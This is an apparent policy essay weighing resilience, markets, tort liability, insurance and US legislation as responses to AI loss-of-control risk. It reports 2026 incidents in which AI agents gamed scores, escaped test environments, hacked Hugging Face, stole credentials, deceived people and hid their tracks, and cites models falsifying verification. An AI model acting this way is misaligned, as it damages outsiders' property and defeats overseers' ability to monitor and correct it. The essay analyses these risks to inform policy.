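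OpenAI's safeguards also assume that biological weapons are slow to make. The company worries less about the model giving one harmful answer, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. OpenAI can interrupt that help to a customer by blocking them or closing their account, but this would not stop an agent with its own copy of the model. OpenAI does count autonomous agents among the threats it considers, and it regards laboratory automation as one of the bottlenecks to watch. If a laboratory will run experiments for anyone who sends instructions over the internet, an agent no longer needs to recruit a skilled human accomplice.

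### Resilience as protection against loss of control

Some researchers who take loss of control seriously also favour defences outside the model. In their playbook, Stix and colleagues say society is highly unlikely to avoid this threat forever. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems more important jobs and more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction or misaligned action could cause loss of control.

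They recommend working on what surrounds the system, because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. An organisation would examine where it uses a system, what the system can reach and has permission to do, and which other systems could fail if this one did. For example, a hospital might let an agent read its appointment records but not change them, and give it no connection to the machines that deliver drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor support much the same principle, known as least privilege.

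Stix and colleagues would keep these measures even if researchers solved alignment, because pure malfunctions would still be possible. This is probably the best safety argument for resilience, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the model. They acknowledge the drawback that people would have to keep the danger in check indefinitely. They also warn that a more advanced system might manipulate its users into giving it extra access, and limits on permissions don't help once the person in charge of them has agreed to lift them.

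Their version of resilience also begins earlier than sector rules do. Their examples of high-stakes settings include AI research and development, critical infrastructure and the military. On that view, an AI company should limit the agents it uses to build its next model at least as strictly as a hospital limits its own agents.

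## Does resilience assume a failure that can be survived?

Limits on what an AI agent can reach will sometimes fail, and resilience is largely a plan for what happens afterward. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition under which a resilient system can go through a shock while "retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity". The system may change a good deal, but it avoids severe damage and keeps working.

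Critics object that resilience has no answer to terminal failures, meaning those that no one could learn from afterwards. Learning from a disaster requires people who can work out what went wrong and are free to do things differently. A hospital that loses its records to criminals still has such people, but human extinction would leave none. The takeover that Christiano describes would also end the learning, even if nobody died, because people would no longer be making the decisions.

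### Recoverable and terminal losses

Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of a serious but recoverable failure, such as a cyberattack that closes its hospitals for a week. Over 50 years it should expect about five of these. If it learns from each one, later failures do less damage, and the country survives the whole period.

If there is also a separate 1% chance of a terminal failure each year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Only a lower yearly risk would improve that figure, no matter how well the five hospital attacks are handled.

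| Yearly chance of a terminal failure | Chance of getting through 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 60% |
| 0.5% every year | 78% |
| 0.1% every year | 95% |
| 1% in the first year, then a tenth lower each year | 90% |

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The last row matters most for resilience. A society that starts with a 1% risk can still do fairly well if it keeps reducing that risk. Smaller failures can help it do so when they have the same causes as the terminal one. An agent that escapes from a laboratory and gets caught could teach people a lot about preventing an AI takeover, while a hospital outage caused by criminals probably teaches them little.

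The line between recoverable and terminal failures is also less sharp than the calculation suggests. Two sceptics of AI doom argue in the Breakthrough Journal that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. They are criticising a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND of ways AI could cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as one of them because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. Their point also holds for resilience, because a war on that scale would leave survivors but might destroy the governments and universities needed to learn from it. Preparation could determine whether society recovered.

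### A risk that might be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept a fixed yearly rate for catastrophic misalignment. They call this risk "speculative" and compare it to the asteroid YR4, because the true risk might be zero and research could show that. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. If nobody intervened, the real chance was either zero or 100%, and further measurements settled which. A 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

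This changes the calculation somewhat. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of getting through 50 years rises from 60% to 68%. More importantly, research that revealed the true rate would be extremely valuable. If the rate were zero, precautions against this danger would be a waste. If it were 2%, the chance of getting through 50 years would be only 36%, and precautions would be urgent. The claim that the risk is speculative is therefore a strong argument for research, which Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund, but a much weaker one for doing nothing until the results arrive.

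Waiting would be a poor substitute for research. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the probability that the dangerous rate is the true one would fall only from 50% to 40%. If it is the true one, society would face a 33% chance of catastrophe over those 20 years.

The asteroid is also easier to study than AI. Watching an asteroid doesn't change it, and astronomers had seven years before the possible impact. AI companies replace their models every few months, so evidence that one generation is safe may not apply to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to test the assumptions behind scenarios like the paperclip maximiser. Research can probably do that for particular kinds of system, but it seems less likely to show that the risk is zero for every system anyone might build.

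The incidents of 2026 provide some of the evidence they asked for. Agents knowingly broke rules to get better scores, which makes it less plausible that the risk is exactly zero, but they showed little sign of seeking power for its own sake. The sceptics in the Breakthrough Journal compare the incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The comparison is only partly fair, because several of the AI systems left their test environments in 2026 and damaged other people's property.

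### Deciding without a probability

Forecasters disagree widely about the size of the risk, and their figures describe different outcomes. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

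Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of the probability estimates for AI existential risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable data or rules. However, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they accept that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, "it may be too late". They also point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion.

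Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse either. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that governments should choose policies that work across a range of estimates, and he didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI.

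Englander is right that ignorance by itself favours neither waiting nor precaution. Which mistake people could correct matters more. If a company stops a training run for a month over an imaginary danger, it loses a month, but if it continues and the danger is real and terminal, nobody can correct the mistake. That favours precaution when it is temporary and requires little sacrifice.

The argument is weaker for measures that have serious downsides or are hard to remove. A long ban on better AI could delay medical treatments, and the deaths of people waiting for them would also be a permanent loss. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that concentrating AI in a few hands could make a catastrophe more likely. A government can therefore justify a short halt after a monitoring failure without knowing the probability of a takeover, but it would need to know much more to justify a permanent ban on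 superintelligence.

### Freedom and controversial premises

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions partly on moral grounds, because they don't think a state may limit freedom on premises that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model might reduce the same risk as a grant to improve hospital security, but only the licence requirement restricts what people may do. They attribute part of the opposition to California's earlier AI safety bill to scholars who found its justification unconvincing and thought the government was exceeding its authority.

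The principle is most persuasive against a rule that makes sense only to people who expect superintelligence soon. It has little force against a rule that companies must contain the agents they are testing, because agents have already broken into strangers' computers, and wanting to stop that doesn't require a controversial belief about the future.

It also leaves out the people who bear the risk. A company that trains a dangerous model exposes everyone else to the danger, and they could reasonably reject the company's belief that the model is safe. So leaving the company alone also needs a justification. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the things that are "valid" to worry about, and says he is glad people are researching them.

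This concern is hard to dismiss as a fringe view. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, though public opinion doesn't settle what is reasonable.

### Prevention as part of resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more direct reply to the survivability objection, because their broad version of resilience includes prevention.

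A 1% yearly risk of terminal failure might combine a 5% chance of a shock, such as a dangerous agent escaping, with a 20% chance that the shock becomes terminal. If better defences halve the chance that a shock becomes terminal, the yearly risk falls to 0.5% and the chance of avoiding terminal failure for 50 years rises from 60% to 78%. So the objection is wrong if it means that resilience can do nothing about terminal failures.

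But defences outside AI companies do little to reduce the number of shocks. If faster research doubled the yearly chance of an escape, that increase would cancel the whole improvement. Reducing escapes requires better control inside the company, which Kapoor and Narayanan have supported since September 2026. With that addition, their resilience programme is also meant to prevent terminal failures where they could begin. The remaining disagreement is whether this prevention would be good enough and whether companies would have to adopt it.

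### Whether danger appears gradually

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to see serious danger coming, which they call the continuity hypothesis. In their September essay on loss of control, they argue that the year's incidents support it, because rogue agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They add that society reacted fiercely even to small harms, and they credit safety campaigners with keeping up the pressure.

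Evidence can count for or against this claim. Early failures can protect people from a later terminal one only if dangerous behaviour appears in weaker systems, somebody notices it, and people act before much stronger systems arrive.

The 2026 incidents are good evidence that dangerous behaviour can appear before agents are able to do damage on the scale critics fear. Agents cooperated without permission, stole credentials and deceived a stranger.

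These incidents are less reassuring about whether people notice. OpenAI was unaware for roughly a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to a letter from members of Congress described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only when it searched old records. An agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in any list of incidents, so the known agents would look fairly bad at hiding even if others were good at it.

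Critics expect later systems to be better at concealment. Nat Purser, who works on US policy for an institute that supports compulsory AI audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. The test results for GPT-6 Astra are mixed. It is hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, but its written reasoning reveals less.

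Developers could test the hypothesis more directly by asking each new model to carry out hidden sabotage in a closed environment and measuring how often the monitors caught it. If the share caught fell steadily while the models' ability to do damage rose, people could no longer count on an early warning. Even if the share stayed high, "gradually" could still mean over a few months, which would leave little time to act.

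### The political response

In a letter of 15 September, ten House members from both parties called the incidents "warning shots" and said Congress "may not receive another". MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that they wanted independent oversight because they no longer trusted companies to choose which incidents to disclose. The House then recessed until after the November elections. The day before, President Trump had called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hurried regulation would make the US lose the race with China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

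Even so, the White House did respond. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A new Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

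CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company should hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

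These commitments are a real response to the warning, because they address the failure that allowed the July attack and apply before a model's release. But the first deadline falls more than five months after the attack, which is long enough for a company to train several new models. The commitments are also only promises, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies is weaker evidence that the warning worked. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

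### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. The channel could help keep a recoverable failure from becoming a terminal one. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche warning that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A quick, credible explanation might prevent retaliation.

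The hotline would work only if both governments knew when to use it. Before the leaders met again in November, the investor Stephen Wu said the main questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. A stolen model, an AI break-in or a market crash might or might not qualify.

At the November meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that clear limits are needed on which decisions stay with people. Without them, he expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". His prediction is almost the reverse of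 the continuity hypothesis, since it assumes that people will see the early failures but do too little about them.

### Hearings and bills

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to act as a rapid-response group, assessing the causes of an AI failure and advising Congress on what to do. That could help Congress learn from incidents, but the caucus is new and untested. The most prominent hearings in early December concerned Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China, and had little to do with escaped agents.

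Congress had several serious bills by then but had passed none of them:

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Have independent organisations evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones | Original Republican co-author not formally on board |
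| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before an advanced model's release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release | Discussion draft from members of both parties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist | Announced in September |

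The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a government can react to a warning without addressing what happened. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill might not apply if the same thing happened again. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test, and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released.

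The SAFE AI Act would come much closer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with recursive self-improvement. Officials could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, so they could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost as soon as the bill passed. Most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027.

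Passing any of these bills over the president's opposition would be difficult. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. Even if they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's usual way of blocking a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members.

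## Can markets and liability restrain developers?

Congress may take years to give officials the power to halt a dangerous model. Until then, AI companies still need customers, and people they harm can sue them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these pressures to provide much of the restraint on developers. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". Both pressures are harder to apply to a model that only its developer uses than to a product that people can see and buy.

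### Safety as a business advantage

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor assign the main responsibility for preventing accidents to AI developers and the organisations that use their systems. They think the market will often give both enough reason to be careful, because poorly controlled systems make costly mistakes. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The founder described the incident publicly, and companies that sell coding agents want to avoid such publicity.

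Their main evidence comes from four companies that developed self-driving cars:

| Company | Approach to safety | Result when they wrote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment and voluntary openness | Best safety record of the four |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment | Worse safety record; lost its licence and was about to close |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |
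| Tesla | Aggressive; critics accused it of using customers as testers | Lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, with the cost still unclear |

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause success here. A year later Waymo was still the American market leader, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review. But four companies are too few to rule out other explanations, and regulators also affected the outcome by revoking Cruise's licence. The comparison is therefore better evidence that markets and regulators together can reward safety than that markets can do so alone.

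Uber's case is the closest to frontier development, because one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, before the company had a driverless service to sell. Public pressure can evidently affect a company during testing. However, that accident happened on a public road, where it was easy to notice. AI developers test their models in data centres, where problems can be harder to notice. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

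Narayanan and Kapoor also describe industries in which the market failed. American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and garment manufacturers competed by neglecting safety, because the costs of accidents fell on other people and because customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger. This kind of competition ended once regulation made companies bear those costs. Governments can do this by inspecting how a company works, making it liable for the results, or requiring labels and certificates so that buyers know what they are getting.

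Social media is their modern example, since its harms are hard to trace to a product and the industry is young. Carmakers now expect blame for a dangerous car, but that expectation took decades to develop, because people didn't at first regard safety as the manufacturer's job.

They raise one more exception, a company so powerful that its failure "might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere. The company going out of business afterward would be little comfort. This is one reason they want governments to spread AI more widely. That would limit how many devices one company's mistake could reach, but it wouldn't stop a single laboratory from training a model that could break into other people's devices.

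### Models without customers

Critics reply that customers can judge only the behaviour they see. A system that behaves well whenever someone is watching will pass both a safety test and a company's trial period. Training can favour systems that merely look reliable. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes a METR survey in which AI companies reported models "falsifying verification" and deliberately hiding that they had failed a task.

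This reply is not very strong for everyday cheating, because a customer whose agent lies about having fixed a program eventually finds out that the program still doesn't work. The reply is much stronger for a system that misbehaves rarely, or only once it has enough access to do serious damage, because the customer could then learn little from years of good service.

When a developer uses its agents internally, there is no outside customer to complain, though the developer does suffer from some of the agents' mistakes. OpenAI's agents took full control of one of its research clusters in July, which gave the company a selfish reason to contain them better. But Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in on its servers. A developer that thinks only of its own losses will spend too little on preventing everyone else's, and liability is supposed to correct this by making the developer pay for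 those losses too.

### What a careless developer owes

The most general way to send that bill is a lawsuit for negligence, in which the victim argues that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

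*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* is the size of the reduction. Suppose extra monitoring would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion break-in from 1% to 0.1%. It would prevent $9 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. Juries rarely do this calculation. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

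Negligence has a big advantage over product liability, the law on defective goods. Product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something, so, as Ramakrishnan points out, it misses harm from internal deployment and from the theft of a model's weights. He imagines a company that uses an unreleased model to promote its chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a psychotic man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks him. The company hasn't sold the model to anyone, but the brother could still sue it for negligence.

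The law is less helpful to a victim like Hugging Face. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. It could therefore exclude a break-in that leaves a company with weeks of repairs. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend developers' duty of care to cover acts by agents that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them. Laws against hacking would then help define what a developer has to prevent.

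He also wants juries to be able to infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone, without further evidence, if that behaviour is bad enough. Otherwise victims may struggle to find an expert to testify for them, because many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them and may still own shares. This would be less of a problem in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's published findings suggest that monitors OpenAI already had could have triggered an alert in time.

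In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan asked policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. A California law signed in 2025 already stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, according to an Axios report (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The law settles who is responsible for an agent's actions, but not how careful a developer must be or which losses it must pay for.

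### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack

The lawsuit that Lotz describes instead relies on California's laws on unfair competition and computer fraud. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, filed it against OpenAI on 29 September 2026. LASST claims that OpenAI employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness, partly because the company turned off safeguards and gave its agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

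The plaintiff is LASST, not Hugging Face, so the group claims harm of its own. It says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This injury is rather indirect. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The company has also pointed to its published technical report, its slower development and the model it held back, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

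LASST wants a court order against further break-ins and unsafe development practices. Florida's attorney general made a broader request the day before LASST sued, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If a judge granted that request, OpenAI would need something close to a licence to develop models, which no American frontier law requires. Such an order could prevent harm instead of compensating for it, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards were good enough and supervise a highly technical company.

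### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion.

Suppose that a $10 billion precaution would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, five times its cost, so it easily passes Hand's test. But it would save the company only $500 million in expected liability, so a company interested only in money would refuse to take the precaution despite the threat of a lawsuit. If the harm were an AI takeover, there might be no working court to hear the case.

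The type of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Ramakrishnan argues this gives a company facing ruin too little reason to choose a safer option, because it would lose everything either way. Under negligence, it might escape liability by showing it took enough care.

He illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes, and the sums show how far the incentive goes:

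| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus everyone's expected harm | Cost plus the company's expected strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The public would be best off with the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability, the company saves money by choosing the basic one. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would choose it, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing more. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to choose the basic one and risk losing the lawsuit. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can improve on strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt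 the company, but in his own example it doesn't lead the company to choose the safest programme.

The example leaves out reputational harm, which some studies find deters companies more than damages do. Executives could also lose their careers, and many would prefer not to cause a catastrophe regardless of the consequences for themselves. But liability could also increase the danger, because a company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and might take more risk in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster towards superhuman AI.

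### Strict liability and damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most ambitious proposal, which is to hold frontier developers strictly liable because even careful development could be very dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. In his 2024 article *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he includes training as well as deployment among the activities that liability should address.

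Weil objects to negligence as a standard because some failures may not result from a missed precaution. If nobody knows how to predict a model's behaviour, a victim can't name the test that the developer should have run. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find it careless to release such a model at all, just as courts have held that some drugs are too harmful to sell. This reply is convincing for public releases but less certain for internal use, where a court would have to decide that a company should not have used its own software.

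Strict liability alone can't make a company pay more than it can afford. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He would make developers pay for that risk earlier. After a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to account for the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused.

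For the $1 trillion company, the gap between expected harm and expected liability is $99 billion. If its conduct also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that a victim can prove in court, punitive damages of $495 billion would close the gap, and the company could just about pay them. If the chance were only 5%, the damages would have to be nearly $2 trillion, more than the company is worth. So punitive damages work only if these smaller accidents are fairly common.

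It would also be hard to put into practice. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, an award of $495 billion would be 49,500 times that amount. The court would also need to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates.

Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The public would then lose the warning those accidents provide, even though the danger remained. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and says damages should depend on how closely the risk of small accidents is connected to the risk of catastrophe. Developers would then gain little by preventing only the small accidents. But courts would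 have to understand that connection better than researchers currently do.

### Who would insure a frontier model

Weil's third measure is compulsory insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which summarises a talk he gave at Harvard, describes cover that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would ensure that victims of a moderate accident were paid. An insurer would also have reason to inspect a developer's containment and charge more if it was poor, so compulsory cover could add an outside check before release.

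Private insurers could not cover the worst cases. If a developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion in harm, a fair premium would be $100 billion a year. The global market for cyber insurance was worth nearly $15 billion last year, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. A government could require a smaller policy, but $10 billion of cover would add only about $10 million a year to the developer's costs for this risk, which wouldn't give the developer much reason to avoid a catastrophe.

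Insurers are already struggling with the ordinary risks. They have few past claims to learn from, and MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those reviewing their wording. The resulting protection varies by type of policy:

- *General liability.* Since January 2026, the standard wording used across much of the United States has allowed insurers to exclude harm from generative AI. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, report that most large insurers have adopted that exclusion or a broader one.
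- *Directors' and professional liability.* Major insurers have sought permission for exclusions here too, some of which would bar any claim arising from the use of AI.
- *Cyber.* Leading insurers have moved the other way and explicitly cover break-ins that AI causes. But the limits can be low. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

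A company in Hugging Face's position probably has better insurance cover than one in OpenAI's. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program. But the developer's own cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack its agent makes on someone else.

This arrangement protects victims but does little to restrain developers. If the victim's insurer pays and doesn't try to recover the money from the developer, companies that might be attacked bear the cost through their premiums. The developer pays only if someone sues it successfully. If the developer's own policy excluded these losses, it could become more careful because it would have to pay from its own funds, but a small developer might not have enough money to pay compensation.

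Insurers particularly dislike losses that hit many customers at once, because they normally pay one customer's claim from the premiums of others who had no accident. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Artzt and deVadoss suggest nuclear power as a precedent. No insurer would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to deal with liability for the largest losses. Public money could similarly help compensate victims of AI, but protecting developers from the largest claims would weaken their incentive to prevent such harm.

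### A reason not to look

Liability can also discourage companies from investigating their own models. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that it knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Anthropic's search of its old test runs, for example, turned up victims who might now have grounds to sue. Anthropic searched anyway, so the threat of lawsuits doesn't always deter companies, but one with less money or a worse record might choose not to investigate.

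Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures make companies pay extra damages when they harm someone through a problem they had not looked for or disclosed. Executives could be personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had never hired independent evaluators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used. Holding companies to their rivals' precautions is promising because each company's improvements would raise the standard for the others.

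Even so, he doubts that better liability rules would be enough, and calls for giving officials or independent experts the legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, was the best way to regulate AI. He wrote then that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

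### Pauses and weakened pledges

Companies did restrain themselves in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After the escape of 20 September, it announced a broader pause that also covered using its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards. In a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

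These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop without a law forcing it to, even while competing with rivals. They also affected work before release, when customers have the least influence. But they followed incidents that had harmed outsiders or embarrassed the companies, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. They aren't evidence that a company would stop for long over a danger only its own staff knew about.

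The companies' written policies give less reason for confidence. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. No company has such a lead in a close race, so the new policy offers the least protection when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

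The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained a similar exception. OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the exception may not last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

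OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's market argument. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned release of a model that would have been hard to sell to cautious businesses. But withholding a release doesn't by itself stop a developer from using the model internally, which carries no risk of losing customers.

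## Precedents for regulating dangerous research before its products exist

Markets and lawsuits restrain developers mostly after something has gone wrong, but rules in some other fields apply earlier. Virologists and nuclear engineers may need permission before they begin certain work, even if nobody will ever sell the result. If such rules reduced danger, they are a precedent for regulating how companies train AI models, unless they worked only because of something AI lacks. In that case, they support Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for regulating how AI is used.

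The closest parallel is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe a new or stronger trait. The controversy is over a small set of experiments that make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or deadlier. Scientists do them to learn how a pandemic might start and how to prepare for one.

### From Asilomar to the ferret experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared creating a new disease, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if researchers matched their containment to the risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available.

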